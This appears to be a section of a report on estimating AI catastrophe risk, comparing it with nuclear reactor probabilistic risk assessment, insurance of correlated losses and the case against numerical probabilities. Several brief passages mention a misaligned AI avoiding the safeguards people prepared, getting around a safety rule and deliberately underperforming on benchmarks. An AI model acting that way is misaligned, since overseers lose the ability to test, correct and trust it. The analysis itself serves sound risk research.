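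Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated it the most and AI experts underestimated it less. This is a reason to give more weight to the panel's rapid-progress figures. It doesn't show that the panel's forecasts of harm are too low, since people can underestimate how fast a technology will advance and still overestimate the damage it will do.

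The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that forecasts AI risk using the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four answers. The models also forecast how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a capability score at the high end of its own forecast for the next six months, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

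AI models can answer hundreds of such questions without tiring, so the institute can ask about many levels of severity, which would make it much easier to fill in the middle of an exceedance curve. However, the dashboard's smaller thresholds combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so they would not produce a curve of deaths alone.

The best models now match superforecasters on the institute's standard test. But Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well the models forecast less conventional questions, such as what would happen under a given condition. An unprecedented catastrophe decades away is very different from an ordinary forecasting question. The four models at launch also came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share mistakes. The range from 1.5% to 7.5% shows how much the models disagreed, and the true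 probability could easily lie outside it.

Other forecasts are hard to place on the same curve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. That death toll falls between the panel's two thresholds, but the forecast covers a single year and includes epidemics that don't involve AI.

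Experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave dangerous AI capabilities alone an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030. The panel's medians imply only about a 15% chance of its much smaller event by 2031 (a 62% chance that it happens at all, times a one in four chance that it happens by then). An exceedance curve can't rise as the harm gets worse, so the two estimates can't lie on the same curve. The Delphi study's broader definition of catastrophe may explain part of the difference.

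### Harm without a ceiling

A reactor accident can't release more radioactive material than the plant contains. Analysts know roughly how much is in the cores and the spent fuel pools, so they can calculate a worst case even if they can't say how often it would happen. Some AI harms have a similar limit. For example, a thief using AI can't take more money from a bank than it holds. But for the most serious scenarios, such as a loss of control over AI, there may be no limit short of human extinction.

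How much it matters where an analyst cuts off the exceedance curve depends on how fast the curve falls. Suppose the frequency of harm of at least size *x* is proportional to 1/xᵃ. If *a* is 2, as in the Dutch rule, accidents with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths contribute a tenth as much to the average harm as those with 100 to 1,000, and the analyst can safely end the curve at some large number. If *a* is 1, every tenfold range contributes equally. If *a* is 0.5, each range contributes about three times as much as the one below it, so the average depends mostly on where the curve ends. In that case, stopping at a million deaths because nothing larger seemed worth modeling would largely determine the average.

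A cutoff like SOARCA's would be risky for AI. Analysts can reasonably ignore a rare accident if a known inventory of radioactive material limits the damage and they have some basis for estimating how often it would happen. Without either, they can't show that what they left out is small.

In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, companies have to supplement probabilities with deterministic guarantees for the worst events. They must show that a system will withstand specified events, however unlikely those events are. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but acknowledge that developers don't yet understand how their models work well enough to offer strong guarantees. They recommend research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until this research succeeds, decisions about the most severe AI risks will have to rely more on uncertain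 probabilities than decisions about reactors do.

### When many users fail together

Many small failures at the same time can also cause severe losses. Cooper and colleagues found that the two reactors at their site were independent except for a few unavoidable links, such as identical components and shared electric power. An AI model can have millions of users, and a single fault can affect all of them at once.

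Insurers have thought about this problem because their business depends on claims being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, for an expected total of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, they will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, so a limit on expected harm would not distinguish between the two cases.

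Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the one truly new problem for insurers is dependence on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. An update might make a model give false answers to a certain kind of question, or a regulator might order it off the market, and either event would affect every company that relies on it. The losses would not be independent, and they would have no clear maximum because the number of users keeps growing. A premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. None of the products they studied covers losses that spread across many insured companies in this way.

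Leung and colleagues worked from public descriptions of insurance products, not the contracts themselves, and had no data on claims. Their conclusion about how such losses would behave therefore rests on argument rather than measurement. They say that a major failure at an AI provider that caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurers would count against their conclusion.

Buying from several suppliers may not help. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that products from different suppliers can depend on the same underlying model. Insurers who use a shared model to calculate their own risks could also all make the same error, although they would all benefit when the provider fixed it.

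Most real cases will fall somewhere between full independence and everyone failing together. Statistical methods can model this, but *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is too little data on past AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses are linked. Analysts would have to use figures from cloud outages or faulty software updates instead. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with one such update, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, according to estimates cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The same report describes catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI agents as almost uninsurable through ordinary private markets.

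Leung and colleagues consider several alternatives, including shared insurance pools, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can pay out when a storm reaches a specified measured strength. Nobody has agreed on a comparable measurement for AI model failures, and an hours-long outage may cause less damage than a subtle error that nobody notices for a month.

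## Judging what the estimate leaves out

The estimate includes only the scenarios that the analyst modeled. Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the scenarios and effects left out. Running more simulations does not reduce it, because each run draws new values for the same inputs and adds no new scenarios.

Analysts know about some omissions. The NRC excluded sabotage from its Level 3 project, and Cooper and colleagues' calculation of how often both reactors would suffer core damage covers only periods when both are running. Analysts also drop scenarios by pruning a long list or setting a frequency cutoff. A reader can at least ask how much these known omissions might add to the estimate.

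Sometimes an omission turns out to be small. An older report from the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that risk studies considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. NUREG-1150 did leave out the pools. When the NRC later included them in the Level 3 project, their cancer risk at the plant studied was about 1% of the risk from one reactor at power, and their economic cost was about 4% of the reactor's.

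Nobody can make the same check for a scenario that nobody has thought of.

### The argument against totals

The total is the sum of the risks from the listed scenarios, so it leaves out any accident that isn't on the list. Nobody can show that the list is complete, because that would mean checking it against accidents nobody has imagined. The total is therefore at best a lower bound, and nobody knows how far below the true risk it is.

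An incomplete total may not even be a lower bound on the true risk. The estimates for the listed scenarios could be too high by enough to outweigh the omissions. For AI uplift, omissions can also raise the total, as when a cyber model leaves out improvements in defense, so readers can't assume the total is too low without considering what is missing.

The history of reactor PRA gives good reason to think the lists have been incomplete. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, reviewed what analysts learned from successive studies. The Reactor Safety Study showed the importance of small coolant leaks, human error and support systems. Later studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants showed that earthquakes and fires were important too, and a French study showed the same for accidents at low power or during shutdown. Apostolakis presents this as continuous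 learning, which it was, but a critic could use the same history to show how often analysts had underrated or left out something important.

### Accidents at more than one reactor

Analysts traditionally performed a PRA for one reactor at a time. Cooper and colleagues mention an early exception, a 1983 study of two reactors at Seabrook in New Hampshire, but the second reactor was never finished. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Analysts had left out such accidents more because of how they usually worked than because they couldn't imagine them, since everyone knew that a site could have several reactors.

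For the Level 3 project, Cooper and colleagues took the main combinations of failures that would damage one reactor and estimated how often the other would be damaged too. They used coupling factors, the chance that a failure at one reactor also happens at the other. The factor was 0.2 for most equipment failures with a shared cause. For the main earthquake failures it was 1, so the team assumed that a part that broke at one reactor also broke at the other. The team deliberately chose high values because there was little data on failures shared between reactors.

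The estimated frequency of core damage at both reactors was 1.3E-05 per year of reactor operation, about 10% of the 1.25E-04 estimated for a single reactor. Earthquakes are the largest cause of accidents that damage both reactors. The second largest, accounting for about a quarter, is loss of the water system that carries heat away from plant equipment.

Ten percent is far more than independent failures would produce. If the two reactors failed independently, the chance of both suffering core damage in the same year would be 1.25E-04 × 1.25E-04, or about 1.6E-08. The estimate from Cooper and colleagues is roughly 800 times higher.

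Leaving these accidents out can make a total too high. Two separate studies, one for each reactor, would together give 2.5E-04 accidents a year at the site. The correct figure is slightly lower, about 2.4E-04, because the studies count each accident that damages both reactors twice. They also would not show that about 1 in 18 of the site's accidents damages both reactors, which could combine two releases and leave operators short of people and equipment. The accident frequency would be nearly right, but an exceedance curve based on it would leave out some of the worst accidents.

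### Predicted and observed accidents

Critics have also compared PRA results with the number of accidents that actually happened. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), describes two complaints that followed Fukushima. One was that simple statistics that included Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima gave much higher frequencies for major accidents than PRAs did. The other was that PRAs had not predicted the Fukushima accident.

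Apostolakis started the project that led to this report because he thought the statistical comparison was oversimplified. In 2014 he presented the American figures:

| | Accident record | PRAs |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for core damage | 1 accident in 3,839 reactor-years | Estimates for 61 reactors |
| Mean core damage frequency (per reactor-year) | 2.6E-04 | 4.7E-05 |
| Range | 1.4E-05 to 7.8E-04 (5th to 95th percentile) | 3.5E-06 to 1.3E-04 (differences between plants) |
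| Mean frequency of a large early release | 2.2E-05 | 4.0E-06 |

The accident record gives a core damage frequency about 5.5 times as high as the PRAs, but it includes only one accident, Three Mile Island, and its range easily includes the PRA mean. If that mean, 4.7E-05 per reactor-year, had been correct for every American reactor from the start, the chance of at least one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years would still have been about 1 in 6. The American record alone is therefore weak evidence against the PRAs.

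The figures for large early releases are even weaker. No American reactor has had one, so dividing the number of releases by reactor-years gives zero. The 2.2E-05 estimate must therefore come partly from what the analyst assumed before looking at the record.

Apostolakis objected more fundamentally that dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation treats all reactors, past and present, as interchangeable. In one of his examples, four assassinations of American presidents in 211 years imply a yearly risk of 1.9%, about 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying on the job, but nobody would use that figure for a president with modern protection. In another, an astronaut is about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The astronaut would surely care whether the failure was the first mission or the most recent one, but the failure rate is 1 in 5 either way.

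Reactors have changed in this way too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own organization to improve plant operations. After Fukushima, plants added portable equipment under the FLEX program. Apostolakis concluded that accidents are useful for learning what can go wrong, but that frequencies calculated from them are of little value to a regulator.

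Raju (2016) disagreed in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*. He used Bayesian statistics to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record and rejected the predictions with very high confidence. He also found that this conclusion held under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards had varied over time and between regions, which answers the complaint about mixing different plants and eras.

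Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used more data by including precursors, which are incidents that could have led to core damage. They looked mainly at Western reactors of the second generation, which makes up most of the current fleet. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent core damage frequency close to the values in current PRAs. This supports Apostolakis, but it is not a fully independent check because their calculation used parts of PRA. They also think PRA has defects as a way to estimate the overall level of risk, and recommend supplementing it with statistics.

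Raju's conclusion and theirs are compatible if the industry's predictions were too low for past reactors but are about right for recent Western ones. The problem with Apostolakis's argument is that regulators change plants after every major accident. If those changes always made the accident irrelevant, no accident could ever be evidence against a PRA.

The number of accidents can also be ambiguous. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were three accidents, but five reactors melted down or exploded. Counting reactors treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, even though they had the same cause.

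### How reactor analysts work with an incomplete list

Kaplan and Garrick responded to the completeness objection by adding a single line to their list that covers all scenarios not listed elsewhere. The list is then complete by definition, and the analyst has to give the added line a probability.

Operating experience can put an upper limit on that probability. Suppose reactors have run for a total of 4,000 years without an accident that was missing from the list. By a standard rule of thumb, an analyst can be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than 3/4,000 times per reactor-year, or 7.5E-04. That limit is 16 times the mean core damage frequency in the American PRAs, so even 4,000 years without such an accident couldn't show that the extra line's probability is small. Its consequence is harder to estimate because nobody knows what the accident would be. Including the line acknowledges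 that the list is incomplete, but does little to help the analyst estimate the missing risk.

Many analysts would use PRA to find a plant's weak points rather than to certify that it is safe. Apostolakis stressed that PRAs inform decision makers about possible accidents and do not predict the future. Siu and colleagues note that the NRC does not rely on PRA results alone. An incomplete list of accident scenarios is more useful for finding weak points than for certifying safety. If fires account for more than half of the listed risk, better fire protection will help even if other scenarios are missing from the list, although spending the money on a missing scenario might reduce risk more.

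But accepting this reply means giving up the total, which is needed to compare a plant with the quantitative health objectives or to hold AI companies to a numerical limit on risk.

Engineers also rely on protections that work for accidents outside the list. Touzet and colleagues describe two of them. The first is a safety margin. When engineers test a reactor design against a sudden break in the cooling system, they also assume the worst single failure of a safety system. A plant that can survive both should also survive many milder accidents, including some that nobody considered. The second is defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that one still works if another fails. A containment building, for example, can hold in radioactive material whether or not an analyst predicted how the accident would start. At Three Mile Island the core was badly damaged,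 but there was no large early release.

Safety layers give much less protection if one event can disable several of them. The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out backup power for several reactors at once. The NRC later required American plants to prepare for natural disasters more severe than those they were designed for. Such preparations can help even without a good estimate of how often the disasters happen.

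### Why the list is harder to write for AI

People can use one AI model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to list every scenario, and they suggest concentrating on those that contribute most to the risk. That is sensible when time is limited, but an analyst can rank only the scenarios already on the list.

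Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can itself find new ways to fail that are missing from the analyst's diagrams. For instance, it might achieve its objective in a way its designers never anticipated. Reactor parts such as pumps don't do this. The researchers recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for risks that nobody can foresee, and they accept that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

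*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that some of the borrowed methods are wrong for AI. Fault trees and similar techniques come from hardware safety, where parts wear out or break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software instead fails because of a mistake in its design, which remains until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same piece of data at the same time. Counting random failures would not help an engineer find that mistake.

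Software engineers respond by following strict design and testing procedures, with stricter ones where a failure would be more dangerous. Khlaaf thinks these procedures are not enough for AI, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Many techniques for checking ordinary software also don't work on these models. She concludes that analysts can't quantify new kinds of AI failure the way they quantify failures of control equipment.

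Her argument is a strong objection to treating a language model as a component with a fixed failure rate, but a weaker objection to using probability at all. A permanent flaw can still cause failures at a measurable rate if the inputs that trigger it arrive at a steady rate. That rate would stop being useful if the developer changed the model or an attacker started looking for those inputs, and both are common with AI. Her argument is also weaker against SaferAI's cyber models, which estimate what attackers do with a working AI rather than how often the AI breaks.

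Khlaaf doesn't reject risk assessment either, and her proposal still combines probability with severity. She would make the list manageable by limiting what it has to cover. Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car should drive safely. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. General-purpose AI models have no such limits, and Khlaaf thinks this is why nobody can properly evaluate their overall risk. She recommends a separate assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

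This would make the list much more complete for a hospital that uses an AI model to summarize patient records. It would help less with misuse, because a criminal has no reason to stay within the uses the developer assessed.

### Adding imagined disasters to the list

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep extending the list. They divide possible disasters into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. A writer can move a disaster from the first group to the second by describing it, and it moves to the third if it happens. Disasters never move back in the model, which assumes that nobody forgets anything.

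For each kind of disaster, they represent the loss over a period as a random sum:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The number of disasters in the period, *N*, and the loss from each one, *Z*, are both random. If the number of disasters doesn't depend on their size, the expected loss is frequency times average loss, as in a reactor PRA. The sources of the scenarios and numbers are new.

One team writes a detailed account of a disaster that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to the estimates for observed disasters and publishes both. The writers then start on the next scenario.

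Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters mainly to control exaggeration. Writers can describe something terrifying without defending its probability, and underwriters can judge that probability to be close to zero. If the same people did both jobs, they might believe a story because they had made it vivid.

They compare this process with an analyst who relies on history and only happens to notice a fraction *π* of the imagined risks. That analyst's estimate falls short by:

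shortfall = (1 − *π*) × expected loss from imagined disasters

If imagined disasters have an expected loss of $10 billion a year and the analyst accounts for only 30% of that loss, the estimate is $7 billion a year too low. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation to have the greatest advantage at first, because an analyst who relies on history may gradually learn about the same risks from other people.

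The mathematics is simple, and most of the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, not to the true risk, which nobody knows. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, and that the analyst who relies on history can't produce a better estimate of the imagined risks. If the underwriters consistently overestimate those risks, the speculative process will produce an estimate that is too high, and ignoring some scenarios could bring an analyst closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues consider this case and find that the analyst who relies on history may then be less likely to call for an unnecessary ban.

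They also acknowledge several other problems:

- The model treats disasters as arriving independently, like calls to a quiet switchboard. In reality one successful attack may lead to others, or damage to a power grid may spread to the banks.
- Writers may imagine mostly dramatic events, or events similar to those they already know.
- A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might avoid the actions that people have prepared for. Some scenarios might therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for other people to check them.
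- People who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains unimagined.

The last problem matters most for judging what the estimate leaves out. Each new scenario removes something from the extra line Kaplan and Garrick add for scenarios nobody has listed, but nobody knows how much is left, and new AI systems may keep adding to it. Carpenter and colleagues would keep writing scenarios as long as another round is worth more than it costs. But applying that rule requires guessing the value of a scenario that nobody has written yet.

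A scenario that gives an exact street corner and time will almost certainly never happen as written, so its frequency is practically zero. It is useful only as a representative of a bin of many similar attacks, and the underwriters would need to know which attacks are in that bin before they could give a sensible frequency.

### What terrorism insurers already do

Part of this process already exists. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to share the cost of extreme terrorist losses between insurers and the federal government. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers under the program, and it asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material in Atlanta on a weekday morning, and insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business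 and injured workers.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit call for the federal government to run a similar exercise for AI. They report that the Treasury has completed 11 rounds and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, and insurers are told to assume that cloud service returns within a week. The whole terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

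Estimated losses exceeded $240 billion in one case, an attack on nuclear power plants that caused a large release. The NRC left this kind of event out of the Level 3 project. The figure is about 170 times that project's estimated cost of an average release from one reactor, and more than 12 times its estimate for the combined accident at both reactors and the pools. The ratios are rough because the estimates cover different losses and areas, but they show how large a known omission can be.

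The $240 billion has no frequency attached. Insurers in the exercise mainly estimate the losses if the attack happens (in Level 3 terms, a conditional consequence), not the probability of the attack, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of what *Dark Speculation* proposes. Insurers have relevant experience estimating such losses, because a damaged data center costs about the same to rebuild whether or not AI helped the attacker. They have much less experience judging how often an AI would cause something that has never happened.

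Carpenter and his coauthors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global or set off other disasters, and that a program for AI might have to grow too large to resemble the one for terrorism. They reply that insurers already study many of the kinds of losses involved, and that in late 2001 most people thought terrorism was impossible to insure. They also think the scenarios would help governments prepare even if the loss estimates were poor.

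The case for trying the exercise is good, since it would cost little and the results would be useful even without a probability for the failure. It would still miss harm that no insurance policy covers. Insurers could estimate claims from a week without cloud services, but the published total would leave out customers' uninsured losses, and it would be of little use for judging the harm from a permanent loss of control over AI.

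### Guarantees in other industries

A longer list would still be incomplete. The five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed also use deterministic analysis, which leaves probabilities aside:

| Industry | Probabilistic part | Deterministic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | PRA covering thousands of accident sequences | The plant must withstand a fixed set of severe accidents |
| Aviation | Ratings of likelihood and severity | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff |
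| Cybersecurity | Simulations of yearly losses | Severity scores for known weaknesses; searches for unsafe interactions |
| Finance | Estimates of how much a bank could lose | Stress tests, such as a severe recession |
| US Navy submarines | Used selectively for new technology | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding |

Organizations vary widely in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks rely mostly on them, with stress tests as a safeguard. The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, requires measurements or test results for certification and does not accept probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Its engineers use probabilities mainly where such evidence doesn't exist yet, for example to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries.

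Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well. A severity score describes how bad a weakness is, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will survive an attack. Cybersecurity is also the most like AI of the five industries, because its systems change quickly and its attackers adapt. The comparison therefore gives less reason for optimism about AI than the nuclear and aviation examples do alone.

Deterministic analysis also needs a list of accidents, although a much shorter one. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers can't yet work from such a list. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to choose a stable set of accidents, and new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model may also find a way around a safety rule that seemed clear. Developers can't directly test some of the worst events, such as a loss of control.

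Even with an agreed list, developers would have trouble proving anything about it. Engineers can test a valve separately and calculate how it affects the rest of a reactor. An AI model has no comparable parts, because training adjusts billions of numbers together and nobody designs what each one does. Touzet and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, will eventually let developers verify some safety properties.

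They also expect the need for guarantees to become urgent at about the same time as risk models become less reliable. An AI capable of the most severe harm may already solve every available benchmark task, or may deliberately do badly on them. Either way, analysts would have little to put into a probabilistic model.

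## Judging whether the numbers are more precise than the evidence

An analyst with very little evidence can still get a number from a model, and that number may look as reliable as one calculated from decades of records. False precision means stating a result more exactly, or with a narrower range, than its inputs support.

Suppose an analyst guesses that three steps have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 7%, and that each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Multiplying them gives 0.42%, but the second digit is meaningless because the true product could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 3.4%. If a regulator's limit were 1%, the analyst couldn't say whether the risk was above or below it, but someone who saw only "0.42%" would think it was below.

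This is a separate fault from leaving out scenarios, which can make a total too low even if its range is honest.

### Reactors and meteorites

The best-known case is the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which showed reactors as about 100 times safer than air travel and roughly as dangerous as meteorites. The NRC went further in its press release, putting the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion and calling nuclear plants about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

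The figure for air travel came from crash counts, while the figure for reactors was calculated because no American commercial reactor core had yet melted. On the same chart, the two looked equally well established. The study estimated the frequency of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a claimed accuracy of within a factor of 5.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency about his misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara. Its members included past critics and defenders of the study.

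### What the Lewis review found

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, because the study had made errors in both directions. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and it dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. They were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5, but they didn't offer a replacement figure.

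Their clearest example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators insert them. The study needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together once in a million. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

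√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

That is one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives:

(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The second answer is 500 times higher, and nothing known about control rods favored one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". When data are this thin, they preferred bounds to a single number, provided the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. Independent failure of all three rods was too implausible to be a useful lower bound.

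They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which started from the failure of a German reactor's emergency shutdown system during a test, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If the system is tested monthly, a fault would last about two weeks before someone found it, which implies about 6 failures in every 100,000 times the system is needed. That is four to five times the study's estimate. The estimate was apparently much less wrong than the study's treatment of the control rods would suggest, but nobody could have known that from the calculation.

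The study also left out other sources of uncertainty. It examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred without widening the error range, although some of the others lacked a safety feature that cut one accident's calculated probability tenfold. Medical experts disagreed about the dose that would kill half of the people who received it, given good hospital care. Their estimates ran from about 400 to 600 rads, enough to double or halve the number of early deaths. The study used 510 rads, and its final error range did not include this disagreement.

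The reviewers were more forgiving about other complaints. Critics had attacked the study for fitting nearly all its data to lognormal curves, some of which fitted badly. Lewis and colleagues thought this would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They also defended the use of expert opinion, without which no estimate would have been possible.

They criticized the executive summary most harshly because they thought it described the report badly and invited misuse. Lewis told the Commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. He said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. Rasmussen had warned the government beforehand that the results would lack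 precision.

The industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's numbers could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 and were most likely too pessimistic. The American accident record that Apostolakis presented in 2014 implies a core damage frequency about five times the 1975 estimate, at the edge of the range that Lewis and colleagues thought too narrow, but it includes only one accident, so it is consistent with either view.

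### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It also agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It did not withdraw the study itself, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

The NRC told its staff that they could use the methods to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate how often a particular system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate. Anyone comparing nuclear power with other hazards had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting probability estimates far lower than experience could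 confirm. From then on, the agency would send out the study only with the Lewis report attached.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks later, and began with a minor fault, a stuck valve and confused operators. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The NRC had disowned the study's estimate of total risk but kept its ranking of accidents, which was more useful.

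Later studies followed much of the advice. NUREG-1150 replaced single values with distributions for its most uncertain inputs and went through two public drafts. The NRC asked for a peer review of the second draft because the results would affect its policy on severe accidents. In *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, Taylor (1991) sent the Commission a volume of comments on the two drafts, with the staff's replies.

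Better practice didn't end the problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had corroded almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner had earlier cited its risk assessment to justify delaying the inspection, and the NRC had accepted an estimated increase of 5 in a million in the probability of core damage. The NRC later estimated that the probability of core damage while the hole existed was 6 in 1,000, about 1,200 times higher. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but few people who saw the first would have expected the second.

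### The case against numbers for an AI catastrophe

Reactor analysts could at least base their estimates on experience with valves and pumps and a few hundred reactor-years of operation. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no comparable evidence to support them. Gunitsky restated the argument, which has three premises, in September 2026.

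1. There is no reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases in which to count how often the event happened. An insurer can count house fires. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, and someone who uses an analogy instead could choose earlier technologies, wars or extinct species and get a very different answer each time.

2. There is no tested theory from which to calculate the probability. Astronomers can work out the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen it happen, because they have tested the laws of motion on other objects. No such theory leads from the properties of an AI model to the number of people it will kill.

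3. That leaves judgment, and nobody has a record of judging events like this. A weather forecaster who says "30%" has said it on hundreds of other days, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of them.

If all three hold, a figure such as 2% is a statement of someone's belief, and a government is wrong to treat it as a measurement.

The premises fit a loss of control over AI very well but fit ransomware badly, since there are past ransomware losses to count, even if the records are poor. A very large cyberattack falls in between, because an analyst can start with recorded attacks but has to extend the trend far beyond them.

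Lewis and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 1978. They defended subjective probabilities by pointing to horse races, where the final betting odds match the results remarkably well over many races. They noted that experts had estimated the probabilities of individual steps in an accident, usually steps they knew from experience, and that nobody had been willing to guess the probability of core melt directly. They expected major errors only where there was no experience at all, such as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. Most questions about AI catastrophe are closer to that case, because there is little experience to base estimates on.

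### Three replies

Supporters of numbers point out that refusing to give one doesn't remove the guess. A regulator who lets a company release a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, and calling it "low" requires the same judgment as calling it 1%. This is the best reason not to treat words as the cautious choice. But numbers, unlike words, can be used in further calculations. One multiplication turns the expert panel's 2% chance of catastrophe into 16 million expected deaths, which sounds like a statistic. A reader who sees that figure in a cost-benefit analysis may never learn that it is based on the panel's opinion.

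People who favor numerical estimates also argue that giving numbers exposes disagreement. Two people who both call a risk "low" may differ by a factor of 100 without noticing. If one says 0.1% and the other says 10%, they can look for the reason. Numerical forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, which is useful for yearly fraud losses but much less so for the end of civilization.

The last reply is that forecasters do have track records, but on other questions. Whether this answers the third premise depends on how much of their skill carries over, and there are reasons to expect that only some of it will.

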